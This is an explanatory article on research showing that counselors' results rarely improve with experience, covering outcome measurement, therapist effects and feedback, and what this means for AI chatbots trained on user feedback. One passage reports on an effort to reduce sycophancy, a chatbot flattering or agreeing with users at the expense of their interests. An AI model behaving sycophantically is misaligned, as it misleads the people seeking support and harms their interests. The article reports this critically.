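# Why counselors often fail to improve with experience, and what this means for AI learning from users

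## How counseling results are measured and what it means to learn from clients

Counseling and psychotherapy treat psychological distress mainly through conversation between a client and a trained practitioner. Researchers use "counselor" and "therapist" almost interchangeably. *Presidential address* (Lambert, 2007) reports that studies since the 1930s have generally found that such treatment helps. But even in clinical trials, where researchers choose the therapists and screen the clients, 35 to 40 percent of clients get no benefit and perhaps 5 to 10 percent get worse.

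Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues found in *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (2016) that therapists' results did not, on average, improve as they gained experience, even though each client would seem to be a chance to learn what works. Many people now also use AI counselors, meaning any AI system used for counseling or emotional support, whether a company built it for that purpose or it is a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. The companies that run these systems collect users' reactions and can use them to change how the systems reply. Whether a human or AI counselor improves by learning from clients depends on what feedback clients give, how accurate it is, and how the counselor or company uses it, if at all.

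### Scoring a client's change

The outcome of counseling is the change in a client's symptoms or daily functioning over treatment. Much of the research on therapists uses the Outcome Questionnaire, or OQ-45, to measure it. The questionnaire takes five to ten minutes, and many clinics hand it out before every session. Of its 45 items, 25 concern symptoms ("I feel no interest in things"), 11 concern relationships ("I have frequent arguments") and nine concern work, school and other social roles. The client marks how often each item applies, from never to almost always. Each answer is worth 0 to 4 points, so totals run from 0 to 180, and a higher total is worse. People in the general population average about 45.

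Goldberg and colleagues place scores of 63 or above in the clinical range, meaning they are more like the scores of people in treatment than those of people outside it. Lambert, who helped develop the questionnaire, starts the range at 64. The difference matters little because it only affects how clients who score exactly 63 are classified.

People's answers on the OQ-45 vary from week to week even when nothing in their lives has changed. Researchers and the questionnaire's publisher, OQ Measures, therefore treat a change as reliable, meaning too large to attribute to that variation, only if it is at least 14 points. The reasoning comes from a formula that Jacobson and Truax published in 1991. The error in a single score is the standard deviation of the scores (roughly, how far a typical score lies from the average) multiplied by the square root of one minus the questionnaire's reliability.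 That error is multiplied by the square root of two, because a change involves two scores, and then by 1.96, so that chance alone would produce a change this large only one time in twenty. With a standard deviation of 18 and a reliability of 0.93, both realistic for the OQ-45, the result is about 13 points, close to the published threshold.

Together, the cut-off and the 14 points place every client in a category. By Lambert's definitions, a client who starts at 80 has recovered if they finish at 60, improved without recovering if they finish at 66, and deteriorated if they finish at 94. A final score of 70 counts as no change, even though the client may feel somewhat better and may be right.

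The questionnaire measures distress better than it measures how someone gets on with other people. Its total scores have a correlation of 0.80 with a standard depression questionnaire, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Their correlation with separate measures of interpersonal problems and social adjustment is only about 0.55. Relationships also change more slowly than symptoms, so a short treatment may end before its effect on them shows.

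### Effect size

Points on the OQ-45 can't be compared directly with points on a different questionnaire, so researchers divide changes in score by the standard deviation to get an effect size, d. Goldberg and colleagues studied 6,591 clients who began in the clinical range and saw 170 therapists at an American university counseling center. The average client's score fell by 17.17 points. The standard deviation was a little over 18, so d was 0.94.

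That is a large change, but only about 52 percent of the clients improved by a reliable amount, and 42 percent ended outside the clinical range.

It also doesn't measure what the counseling did. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, and some of them would have recovered anyway. According to an article from the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, treatment makes a difference only if the client would have fared differently without it. So counseling may also have helped a client whose score never changed, if that client would otherwise have gotten worse. The university study had no untreated group, so we can't tell how much of the 0.94 was due to the therapists.

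In studies with a comparison group, researchers calculate d by subtracting the average change in that group from the average change in the treated group and dividing the difference by the standard deviation. De Jong, Conijn and colleagues (2021), in *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out*, measured effects this way wherever the data allowed. Suppose the university center had also followed a group of untreated students whose scores fell by 11 points. The counseling would then account for about 6 of the 17 points, and 6 divided by 18 is a d of 0.33. That is about a third of the d calculated without a comparison group, although the treated clients improved by the same amount. A d of 0.3 would be poor for change from before to after treatment but can be respectable for a difference between two groups.

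### Satisfaction, alliance and outcome

Clients can also rate their satisfaction with the service, which is separate from whether their symptoms have fallen. The usual instrument is the Client Satisfaction Questionnaire. *Relationship between satisfaction with mental health services, personal recovery* reproduces its eight questions. Clients rate the quality of the service and the amount of help they received, and say whether they would recommend the program to a friend or come back to it. One question, about whether the services helped the client deal more effectively with problems, comes close to measuring outcome. But the answer is still an opinion about the service, and a client could answer positively and still score 85 on the OQ-45.

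The working alliance is the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on the goals and tasks of treatment. Some clinics measure it with a short form at the end of every session. A stronger alliance is loosely associated with better outcomes. *Beyond Measures and Monitoring* (Miller, Hubble and colleagues, 2015) cites a pooled analysis of 190 studies in which alliance accounted for 8 percent of the variation in outcome, a correlation of a little under 0.3.

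Client satisfaction is also only loosely related to outcome. *A digital Norwegian version of the client satisfaction questionnaire 8*, a study of outpatient mental health care, found only a small-to-moderate correlation between satisfaction and change in symptoms. *When 'good outcome' does not correspond to 'good therapy'*, by De Smet, Von Below and colleagues, examined four clients who found their therapy disappointing even though their symptoms had fallen by a reliable amount. The researchers chose these clients because they were unusual, so the study shows that satisfaction and symptom change can diverge, but not how often. The opposite could also happen if a client looked forward to every session for a year but was as depressed at the end as at the start.

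Satisfaction is much easier to measure than outcome. A client can rate a session as they leave, but recovery takes weeks to appear, and someone has to keep asking about it. Satisfaction is therefore a tempting proxy, or substitute measure, for outcome. Because the two are only loosely correlated, a counselor can raise satisfaction without doing much to help clients recover.

### What it takes to learn from a client

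Suppose a therapist gives a new client written exercises to do between sessions. The client's OQ-45 score rises from 82 to 90 over four sessions, while clients who start near 82 have usually dropped to the mid-70s by then. The therapist notices the gap, asks about it, and hears that the exercises remind the client of failing at school. The therapist stops assigning them and watches the next few scores to see whether that helped.

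Learning from experience means acting, receiving a signal, comparing it with a standard, changing what you do, and testing the change. De Jong and colleagues describe a theory that emphasizes the comparison. Clinicians have a reason to alter the treatment if they see a gap between the feedback and a goal, and otherwise they carry on. A score of 90 is not much use to a clinician who does not know what is normal after four sessions. The process can also fail at any other step. The client may never fill in a form, or the therapist may read the score and do nothing, or may change course without checking whether the change worked.

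If the client in the example recovers, the therapist has made a successful case adjustment, using feedback about one client to change that client's treatment. Skill growth, by contrast, means getting better results with later clients because of what the therapist learned from earlier ones, for instance by noticing in the first session that the next client also hated school. Miller and colleagues liken monitoring clients' scores to using a GPS device, which alerts drivers who have left the route and guides them back if they follow the directions, but does not make them better at navigating.

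To show that a therapist's skill had grown, you would need to see average outcomes rise over a long run of clients, which is hard to see from inside a practice. In the university study, the standard deviation of individual clients' effect sizes was 1.10, larger than the average effect, so a therapist with three recoveries in a row may have learned something or may have been lucky.

### How feedback changes an AI system

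A chatbot runs on a language model, a program whose replies depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The model first learns language from an enormous body of text, and developers then train it on feedback. The model generates two or more replies to the same message, and a judge picks the best one. The judge may be a paid rater, a user, or another AI model following written instructions. Training needs far more judgments than people could supply, so developers often train a second model to predict which replies the judges would prefer. This second model gives each reply a score, called the reward. The training software then adjusts the weights to make high-reward replies more likely and low-reward replies less likely. After many rounds, the developer has a new version of the model, which it can test and release in place of the old one.

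This process includes all the therapist's steps, but its standard is usually the judge's immediate preference between two replies. That matters for counseling because if no judge ever learns whether the user was sleeping better a month later, better sleep has no influence on the weights.

User feedback includes thumbs up or down, ratings, continued use and return visits, and it does not have to feed directly into the reward used in training. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes an effort to reduce sycophancy in the relationship advice given by the company's chatbot, Claude. Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The researchers wrote artificial scenarios based on the ways real users push back. The model produced two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the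 company's written account of how Claude should behave. The researchers used user feedback for testing. Pressing thumbs up or down shares the conversation with Anthropic, and the researchers had the new models continue shared conversations in which older models had behaved badly. The new models did better, but Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the gain came from this training, because many things change between versions.

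All of this happens before release, and a chatbot's weights normally stay fixed while people are talking to it. If it recalls in June that a user's father died in March, that is typically because the software saved a note and added it to the model's input. If the note is deleted, the chatbot loses that information. This kind of memory allows case adjustment, since it makes replies fit one user better without helping the next grieving user. Retraining changes the weights, so it affects the replies that everyone gets, including people who never pressed a feedback button. (A company can also reach every user by rewriting the standing instructions included at the start of each chat.) Retraining can therefore produce something like skill growth for far more people than any therapist could see, but it can spread a bad lesson just as widely.

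### How many people use AI for emotional support

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, conducted in February 2026. One in ten adults, and one in five of those under 30, said they used chatbots for emotional support. About half of all adults used chatbots, so roughly one chatbot user in five used them for this purpose. In a separate study, reported in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026), nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, almost half had. The second study's broader wording probably explains some of the gap.

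Counting conversations gives much smaller numbers, since a person who confides in a chatbot once a month may use it for work every day. In Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), 2.9 percent of about 4.5 million conversations were emotional or personal exchanges of this sort. The company's 2026 study put requests for personal guidance at about 6 percent, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the later definition included questions about careers and money, which made up more than a third of those requests. Some people in that study told Claude they were using AI because they could not find or afford a professional.

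## How much therapists differ and what years of practice change

Some therapists get better results than others. If therapists learned a lot from their clients, most of the best ones should be experienced, and each therapist's results should improve over the years. Researchers can check both predictions using records from clinics that give every client the same questionnaire before and after treatment.

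### Separating the therapist from the client

A therapist's average result depends partly on the therapist and partly on which clients they saw. Researchers separate the two with a multilevel model, which treats each client's outcome as the sum of an overall average, an amount shared by all of that therapist's clients, and a remainder specific to the client. The model estimates how much the last two parts vary. Dividing the therapist-level variation by the total variation gives the intraclass correlation. This is the therapist effect, the share of variation in outcomes that is due to which therapist the client saw.

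Saxon, Firth and Barkham (2016), in *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors*, applied the model to 4,034 clients of 61 therapists in a British city's public therapy service. They measured outcome with the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, and adjusted for clients' employment, ethnicity and initial depression and anxiety. The variance was 34.6 among clients of the same therapist and 2.1 between therapists, so therapists accounted for 5.8 percent of the total. The rest came from differences among clients, events in their lives and error in the questionnaire.

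Even a 5.8 percent share amounts to a sizable difference between therapists. The variance of 2.1 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Clients of a therapist one standard deviation above average therefore improved by about 3 points more than clients of a therapist one standard deviation below, when the average client improved by 6.8. The difference between the service's two treatments was only 0.8 points. These were counseling and cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches clients to test and change habitual thoughts and behavior.

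Of the 61 therapists, 43 were statistically indistinguishable from the average, eight were clearly above it, and ten were clearly below it. On average, 64 percent of the top group's clients recovered, compared with 26 percent of the bottom group's. These figures exaggerate the difference somewhat, because the researchers picked the two groups using the same outcomes they then compared, so lucky therapists were more likely to end up in the top group and unlucky ones in the bottom. The groups' average improvements were 5.7 points apart. If the model's estimate of how much therapists differ is right, even a perfect ranking would put only about 4.5 points between the best eight and the worst ten.

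### Why the estimates vary

Saxon and colleagues report that earlier studies most often put the therapist effect at 8 or 9 percent. *Therapist facilitative interpersonal skills and training status* cites a pooled analysis with a range of 6 to 9 percent. Gossmann (2022), in *Work involvement and work satisfaction of psychotherapists*, cites a study that found about 5 percent.

Several large recent studies found smaller differences between therapists. Janse, Geurtzen and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Therapist Effect*, studied brief therapy at a Dutch mental health facility. *Routine Online Psychological Therapy in an Insurance-Based Care Setting* evaluated an online service. Heinrich, Zagorscak and colleagues (2026), in *A secondary analysis investigating therapist-effects in a guided internet-based intervention for adults*, analyzed data from three trials of an internet program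 for depression, in which clients worked through set modules and a therapist sent written feedback on each one.

| Study | Setting | Therapists | Clients | Therapist effect on symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxon and colleagues | British public therapy service | 61 | 4,034 | 5.8% |
| Janse and colleagues | Dutch brief therapy | 68 | 5,582 | 2.6% |
| Goldberg and colleagues | American university counseling center | 170 | 6,591 | 1% |
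| *Routine Online Psychological Therapy in an Insurance-Based Care Setting* | Online therapy | 91 | 1,221 courses of treatment | 0 to 2.9%, depending on the questionnaire |
| Heinrich and colleagues | Guided internet program | 10 to 40 per trial | 4,589 in three trials | 0.2 to 0.7% |

Janse and colleagues cite a review in which estimates of the therapist effect ranged from 0.2 to 30 percent. Chance explains some of that range, since a study with few therapists can't measure the differences among them precisely. Heinrich and colleagues describe an earlier study of a similar internet program, with ten therapists and about ten clients each. The estimated therapist effect was 7 to 11 percent for depression and zero for anxiety, and none of those figures was statistically significant. In their own study of thousands of clients, Heinrich and colleagues found an effect of less than 1 percent.

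How much therapists differ also depends on the setting. Janse and colleagues cite research that found the largest therapist effects in primary and secondary health care and the smallest in university clinics, charities and workplace services. The severity of clients' problems may partly explain this. Chow, a psychologist who writes about how therapists develop, notes that differences between therapists are larger among clients who start treatment in greater distress. Tightly scripted treatment also leaves therapists less room to differ. In the internet trials, therapists adapted prepared blocks of text, and a supervisor checked their first two messages for each module.

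The choice of measure can change the answer even for the same therapists. In the online service, the therapist effect was 1.5 percent for depression, 2.9 percent for anxiety and zero for stress. Janse and colleagues found 2.6 percent for change on the OQ-45, 3.8 percent for client satisfaction and 7.2 percent for the number of sessions. They also compared therapists' averages on different measures, including satisfaction, symptom change and dropout, and no correlation was stronger than 0.32. A therapist's satisfaction ratings were therefore a poor guide to how much the clients' symptoms fell. (The symptom figures are less secure than they look, because on average 38 percent of a therapist's clients had no OQ-45 change score.)

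### What a small percentage means for a client

If the therapist effect is 5 percent, therapists account for 0.05 of the variance in client outcomes. The standard deviation among therapists is the square root of that, or about 0.22 standard deviations of client outcomes. A therapist one standard deviation above the average therapist and another one below therefore differ by a d of about 0.45. If the effect is 1 percent, the standard deviation among therapists is 0.1, and the two differ by 0.2.

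At the university center that Goldberg and colleagues studied, the standard deviation of clients' changes on the OQ-45 was about 20 points, so a d of 0.45 would be 9 points and a d of 0.2 would be 4. Both are below the 14 points that count as reliable change for a single client, but an average gain of 9 points across a caseload would be well worth having.

Finding out which therapist is which is harder. The average therapist at the center had 39 clients in the data. The reliability of a ranking is the share of the variation in therapists' observed averages that reflects real differences between them. It depends on the number of clients per therapist, n, and the intraclass correlation, ICC:

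reliability = (n × ICC) / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

With 39 clients each, the reliability is 0.67 if the therapist effect is 5 percent and 0.28 if it is 1 percent. With a 1 percent effect, nearly three quarters of the variation in a league table of therapists would be noise. If the same two therapists, one standard deviation above average and the other one below, were compared on 39 clients each, the worse therapist would have better results about one time in fifty with a 5 percent effect and almost one time in five with a 1 percent effect.

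Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would require 76 clients per therapist if therapists account for 5 percent of the variance in outcomes, and 396 if they account for 1 percent. The busiest therapist at the center had 360 clients, and half the therapists had 19 or fewer. A clinic like this one could know that its therapists differ without being able to tell which ones are best.

### What predicts better results

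Vocisano (2004) looked for predictors of clients' improvement in a trial of treatments for chronic depression and found no relationship with the therapist's sex, age or years of experience. Clients improved more if their therapist put more emphasis on the therapeutic relationship, had a smaller caseload, favored a psychodynamic approach (one that looks for unconscious conflicts) or worked as a supervisor. These are correlations from one trial, and the supervisors may have been made supervisors because they were already good therapists.

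Expert ratings of therapists' technique have a mixed record of predicting how much patients improve. Bergvall, Linde and colleagues (2024), in *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, had 29 therapists in Stockholm conduct a session with someone playing a patient. About three quarters passed the standard threshold for competence in CBT. But neither competence scores nor ratings of how closely the therapists kept to the method predicted how much their real patients improved. Only 23 of the therapists treated patients in the study, averaging fewer than four each, so it could easily have missed a modest relationship. Pooled analyses that Bergvall and colleagues cite found correlations between competence and outcome of 0.03 to 0.17 across therapies, but 0.38 for CBT for depression.

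Tests of interpersonal skill look more promising. In a 2009 study that *Therapist facilitative interpersonal skills and training status* cites, Anderson and colleagues showed 25 therapists at a university counseling center video simulations of difficult moments with clients and had raters score their responses. The therapists' 1,141 clients completed the OQ-45 at each session. The test scores helped explain why some therapists got better results than others, but scores on a separate social skills inventory did not. Age predicted results when the researchers analyzed it with other background facts, but not once they added the test scores.

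The study included only twenty-five therapists, and it doesn't show where the skill came from. It may come from training or practice, or people may have it before they enter the profession. If it came mostly from practice, you would expect years of experience to predict results too.

### Comparing new therapists with experienced ones

Many therapists believe that experience helps. Chow mentions a survey of 176 therapists in which only a little over a third doubted it or were unsure. But therapists tend to overrate their own results, so their belief isn't strong evidence that experience helps.

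Early researchers compared therapists with different amounts of experience and reached conflicting conclusions. *On the relationship between therapist experience and psychotherapy outcome* describes two of these comparisons. In 1971 Bergin sorted 48 studies by the therapists' experience. He counted positive results in 53 percent of the studies with experienced therapists and 18 percent of those with inexperienced ones. In 1977 Smith and Glass found zero correlation between therapists' years of experience and outcomes from 475 studies. They cautioned that therapists in such studies tend to be quite inexperienced, so there may have been few veterans to compare.

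The main evidence that experience helps is a 1995 review by Stein and Lambert. According to Goldberg and colleagues, it found that more experienced therapists had modestly better outcomes and fewer dropouts. However, some of its comparisons were between trainees and professional staff, which mixes the effect of training with the effect of practice. More recent studies have generally found no advantage. For example, *Differences Among Trainees in Client Outcomes Associated With the Phase Model* (Budge, Owen and colleagues, 2012) compared therapists at four stages, from beginning trainees to psychologists. Goldberg and colleagues count it among the studies in which the more experienced therapists did no better.

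Comparing therapists with different amounts of experience is difficult because they also differ in other ways. Clinics may send harder cases to senior staff, which would hide an improvement in skill. Weak therapists may leave the profession, which would make the remaining veterans appear to have improved. Years since degree is also a crude measure of experience, since one therapist may see five clients a week and another 25.

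*The effect of therapist experience on psychotherapy outcomes (2005)*, by Leon and colleagues, came closer to a direct test by comparing 83 pairs of clients. The clients in each pair had similar backgrounds and symptoms and had seen the same therapist at different times. Overall, the second client improved no faster than the first, but the second did improve faster in pairs seen between 15 and 75 days apart. Perhaps the lessons of one case help with a similar one while they are fresh, but this result comes from only some of the 83 pairs and could be due to chance.

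### Following the same therapists over time

Goldberg and colleagues' 2016 study was the first large one to follow the same therapists' results over time. It used 18 years of records from a university center, covering 170 therapists with between five months and almost 18 years of data each, averaging 4.7 years. The center assigned clients mainly by which therapist had an opening, not by severity, so experienced therapists weren't systematically getting the hardest cases.

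The researchers calculated each client's effect size from the first and last OQ-45 scores and fitted this model:

Yᵢⱼ = γ₀₀ + γ₁₀(Time) + U₀ⱼ + U₁ⱼ(Time) + eᵢⱼ

Y is the improvement of client i, who saw therapist j. Time is the number of years since that therapist's first client in the records. γ₀₀ is the average result with therapists' first clients, and γ₁₀ is the average change in results per year, which would be positive if therapists improved. The two U terms let each therapist's starting point and rate of change differ from the average. The last term, e, is the part of a client's result that the other terms don't account for. The researchers also ran the model with the number of previous clients in place of years.

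The average change was −0.012 a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.021 to about −0.004. Clients still improved by 0.94 on average, so the decline was very slight. Over ten years it would total about 2 points on the OQ-45. Goldberg and colleagues also expressed it as one fewer successful outcome per 148 clients each year. The model based on previous clients also showed a small decline, of 0.002 per client.

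The decline remained when the researchers adjusted for clients' initial severity and length of treatment, and for therapists' age, caseload and years since starting graduate school. It also remained when they left out extreme cases and therapists with less than a year of data. The pattern was the same when they defined success in other ways, such as whether the client ended treatment outside the clinical range.

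Some therapists may have improved, contrary to the overall trend. When the researchers drew a separate trend line for each therapist, 67 of the 170 lines, or 39 percent, sloped upward. But many of the lines rest on so few clients that luck could tilt them either way, so an upward slope doesn't by itself show that a therapist became more skilled. If no therapist had changed at all, about half the lines would still have sloped upward. The steepest upward line showed a gain of 4.6 standard deviations a year, which is too large to be explained by growing skill.

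The multilevel model is a better guide because it gives less weight to therapists with few clients. In that model, therapists' trends differed by a small but real amount, with a standard deviation of about 0.017 a year. If those trends follow a bell curve, roughly a quarter of the therapists were truly improving. A therapist whose trend was two standard deviations above average would gain about 0.02 a year, or 4 points on the OQ-45 over a decade.

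These therapists could all look up their clients' OQ-45 scores throughout treatment and use them as they saw fit, so access to outcome data was not enough to improve their results. The study had no comparison group without scores, so we can't tell whether the therapists would have declined faster without them. Goldberg and colleagues also had little information about how hard the therapists were trying to improve or how they went about it. This may matter, because one agency whose therapists did improve had a clearer system of feedback.

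### How far the result applies

The study covers one counseling center, where clients were 22.6 years old on average, half came for six sessions or fewer, and few had severe mental illness. Therapists who treat clients with psychosis or long-standing trauma may have more to learn, and those clients would give them more chance to show improvement.

Half the therapists also had less than about two and a half years of data. Goldberg and colleagues cite an estimate that therapists take 15 years on average to develop their own style, and hardly anyone in the study was observed for that long. If therapists improve slowly, or suddenly after many years, the improvement might not appear in these records.

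Some therapists may also have already learned most of what practice could teach them, since on average they had started graduate school about five years before their first client in the records. Goldberg and colleagues tested this by checking whether therapists with less prior experience had better trends, and found no sign that they did. But the center's results were already on a par with those of clinical trials, which may have left all the therapists little room to improve.

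The decline may not reflect a loss of skill. Goldberg and colleagues note that counseling centers have been seeing more students in considerable distress, so therapists may have had harder cases as they gained experience. Adjusting for students' first OQ-45 scores partly corrects for this, but two students with the same score can still differ in how hard they are to help.

Germer, Weyrich and colleagues (2022), in *Does practice really make perfect?*, repeated the study with 241 therapists and 3,432 patients at a German university's outpatient clinic. They mostly found no relationship between experience, measured in either days or patients treated, and symptom change, recovery or early termination. According to Heinrich and colleagues, the estimated decline in the German data was about 0.03 standard deviations per 100 patients, compared with 0.20 in the American data.

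Germer and colleagues found preliminary evidence that as therapists gained experience, they needed fewer sessions to reach the same result. That would help, especially at a clinic with a waiting list. But in the American data, Goldberg and colleagues found that improvement per session declined slightly with experience.

In the two trials of the internet program that recorded the order of clients, the typical therapist had guided 59 people in one trial and 191 in the other through the same modules, with a depression score on screen before most modules. Clients whose therapists had treated more people were no more likely to complete the program or improve substantially. In one trial, clients' average improvement shrank by 0.58 PHQ-9 points for every 100 clients the therapist had already treated, and in the other it hardly changed. The work was unusually repetitive and came with regular scores,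 but much of the treatment came from the modules, so therapists may have had little to get better at.

"No improvement" is a safer summary of these studies than "therapists get worse." The average decline was statistically clear but tiny at the American center, and close to zero in Germany. The evidence against substantial improvement is much stronger, because even the most favorable value in Goldberg and colleagues' confidence interval is a slight decline.

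### Keeping clients past the second session

Goldberg and colleagues did find one improvement. As therapists gained years of experience, fewer of their clients left after only one or two sessions. The original article mistakenly said that the researchers had coded early termination as 0 and staying as 1, which would have made their negative coefficient mean that more clients were leaving. *Correction to Goldberg et al. (2016)* (2023) explains that the article had reversed these codes. Early termination was 1, so the coefficient means that fewer clients left.

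The improvement was small. The odds of early termination fell by about 2 percent for each year of experience. If 20 percent of a new therapist's clients left early, about 17 percent would do so ten years later. When the researchers measured experience by the number of previous clients instead of years, the pattern was weaker and could have been due to chance.

Other research contradicts this. *What therapist experience, a nickel, and cup of coffee have in common* (Miller, 2024) describes a study by Bugatti and colleagues of more than 2,500 therapists, whose clients dropped out at higher rates the longer the therapists had been in practice. The rise was steeper among therapists whose clients paid higher fees out of pocket. HealthDay's *Therapists' Well-Being Tied to Client Dropout Rates* covers a 2026 study of 141 therapists and 12,988 clients in a digital mental health network. About 28 percent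 of clients left before a third session, and the rate was slightly higher for therapists with more years in practice.

Students at the university center paid nothing beyond their tuition, which may be part of the reason for the difference. Experience does not always improve retention. Even when it does, clients may not be recovering more, because a therapist can become better at persuading them to return without becoming better at treating them.

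### A more favorable result from supervised trainees

The most encouraging recent study, which Chow describes in detail, is Zumbul and Kivlighan (2026). It used 16 years of records on 45 doctoral trainees and 192 clients at an American university's counseling service. Treatment was long, averaging about 60 sessions, and clients completed the OQ-45 every eighth session. The researchers measured experience as hours of supervised contact with clients. More hours were associated with lower client distress (d = 0.31), and the association was stronger for clients who started out more distressed.

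These trainees had far more help than most working therapists. They met a supervisor individually every week and in a group every two weeks, and the supervisors reviewed recordings of their sessions. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of experience from the effect of supervision. Trainees also gain hours while treating each client, so part of the apparent effect of experience may be clients getting better over 60 sessions.

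Zumbul and Kivlighan expected experience to help more with the clients a trainee saw later, but found no such pattern. Chow takes this to mean that trainees learned how to help each client but didn't carry what they learned over to the next. This is plausible, but the trainees averaged only four or five clients each, so the study had little chance of detecting growth from one client to the next.

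## Why ordinary practice teaches therapists little

People get better with practice when they can see what their actions led to, and therapists usually can't. Tracey, Wampold and colleagues argued in *Expertise in Psychotherapy* (2014) that psychotherapy is a profession without demonstrated expertise, and attributed much of this to the poor information therapists get about their results.

### What therapists don't get to see

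Suppose a therapist starts asking grieving clients to write a letter to the person who died. By the end of the hour, the therapist knows whether the client cried, seemed relieved or changed the subject. A drop in depression takes weeks to show, and by then client and therapist have talked about many other things, so it is hard to tell whether the letter helped. The follow-up article *Improving Expertise in Psychotherapy* (Tracey, Wampold and colleagues, 2015) notes that few therapists get measurements at the end of treatment, let alone six months or a year later. Without these measurements, a therapist who misjudged the client's progress at the last session won't find out unless the client comes back.

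Many clients stop coming. *Therapist Expertise in Psychotherapy Revisited* (Hill, Spiegel and colleagues, 2017) cites a review in which 17 percent of experienced therapists' clients dropped out, compared with 27 percent of trainees' clients. Many give no reason, according to the University of Kansas's *Professor authors study examining idea that psychotherapy is a field without expertise*, so the therapist may never learn what went wrong. Some leave because they feel better, and the therapist doesn't learn that either. Dropout also makes the therapist's record look better than it is. If 20 clients start, five quit without improving and ten of the other 15 improve, the success rate is 50 percent, but it looks like 67 percent if the therapist counts only the clients who stayed.

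Clients who do improve can also mislead a therapist, because people often get better without therapy, according to a psychology textbook from Macmillan. If half the grieving clients would have recovered anyway, the letters will seem to work half the time even if they have no effect.

A therapist can't see how a client who wrote letters would have done without them. The next best option, comparing that client with clients who didn't write letters, can mislead because therapists tend to suggest the exercise to people who seem ready for it, and those people may have been more likely to recover anyway. Comparing results with colleagues is no easier, because therapists work in private and, as Tracey and colleagues point out, have no readily available norms for a whole caseload.

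Clients may also want to spare the therapist's feelings. Someone who finds the letter pointless may write it anyway and say that it helped. It's hard to know how common this is, since a client who hides dissatisfaction can look the same as a satisfied one. Questionnaires don't fully solve the problem. Hill and colleagues describe a "hello-goodbye effect," in which clients exaggerate their troubles at the start to show they need treatment, then play them down at the end because they want to stop. Other clients defensively report that they are functioning normally when they aren't.

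Therapists can misread even good information. James Lichtenberg, who co-wrote the 2014 article, told the University of Kansas that therapists tend to look back for evidence that confirms what they already believe. A therapist who likes the letter exercise may remember the client who wept with relief and decide that the one who got worse wasn't ready for it.

### Where experience does build skill

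Tracey and colleagues took their central claim from psychologist James Shanteau's 1992 review of research on experts. Kahneman and Klein summarize his findings in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and grain inspectors showed expertise, while experienced stockbrokers, court judges, clinical psychologists and psychiatrists performed poorly. Experts did well when outcomes were predictable, feedback was good and the thing they were judging stayed the same, as a grain sample does during inspection.

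Robyn Dawes's 1990s book *House of Cards* attacked psychotherapists' claims to expertise. *Is Expertise in Psychotherapy a Useful Construct?* (Rønnestad, 2016) describes Tracey and colleagues' argument as an extension of that critique. Much of the older evidence concerns prediction. Kahneman and Klein cite a pooled analysis of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared professionals' judgments with mechanical rules or formulas. The rules or formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, the professionals were more accurate in eight, and the other 65 showed no difference.

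Robin Hogarth separated "kind" learning environments, where feedback is accurate and reliable, from "wicked" ones, where it is missing or biased. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) gives weather forecasting as his example of a kind environment. His best-known example of a wicked one, retold by Kahneman and Klein, is an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands between patients. The hunches kept coming true because he was spreading the disease. Something milder could happen in therapy if a therapist decides early that a client is "resistant" and becomes a little cooler, and the client then withdraws.

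Kahneman studied errors of judgment, and Klein studied the skilled intuitions of fire commanders and nurses. They expected to disagree but settled on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must contain cues that have a stable relation to what happens next, and the person must have had enough chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. They found that how confident a person feels is a poor guide to whether either condition holds.

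Some parts of a therapist's job may meet these conditions. Kahneman and Klein mention psychotherapists among the professionals who get ample feedback on short-term tasks but whose feedback on long-term judgments is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous." A therapist finds out within seconds whether a remark offended a client, and within a week whether the client came back. This difference in feedback would fit the pattern at the American university center, where therapists became slightly better at keeping clients past the second session but no better at reducing their symptoms.

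### Whether client outcomes are the right test

Tracey and colleagues claim that, across the profession, time spent in practice doesn't bring better results, though they don't deny that some individual therapists are very good. Hill and colleagues reply that researchers have failed to find expertise because they have defined it badly. Hill and colleagues define it as the highest levels of ability, skill, professional competence and effectiveness, and offer eight criteria for assessing it. They give the most weight to performance, meaning how well the therapist builds relationships and uses techniques, followed by the therapist's thinking about cases and the clients' outcomes. They give less weight to experience, personal qualities, credentials, reputation and self-assessment.

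By some of these criteria, experience seems to help. In one study that Hill and colleagues cite, more experienced therapists formed stronger alliances with clients who were insecure in close relationships, though not with secure ones. In others, experts saw more meaningful patterns in what clients said than novices did. Hill and colleagues also object that much of Tracey and colleagues' evidence concerned diagnosis and prediction, which are different skills from treating someone.

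They accept outcome as one criterion but not the only one. They cite an estimate that clients themselves and events outside therapy account for about 40 percent of the variation in outcomes. Unless clients are assigned to therapists at random, a therapist with good results may just have easier clients. Most studies also measure only symptoms, but clients may have wanted to understand themselves better or find more meaning in life.

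Rønnestad agrees that outcome is probably the best single criterion, but thinks it needs a description of what successful therapists do, since a score alone gives a trainee nothing to imitate. Rønnestad also argues that Shanteau's conditions suit people who judge objects, such as grain inspectors, whereas a therapist and client keep changing in response to each other, so stable, repeated conditions never arise. This is a fair reason not to expect therapists to resemble people who judge objects, but it also supports Tracey and colleagues' conclusion, because therapists should find it even harder to learn from experience if no two situations are alike.

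Rønnestad's example of expertise is a study of highly reputable and experienced therapists in private practice. Their clients improved on the OQ-45 by a d of 1.45 from the start of treatment to three or four years after it ended. That is impressive, particularly because it lasted, but it doesn't show that experience was responsible. Less experienced therapists might have done as well with the same clients.

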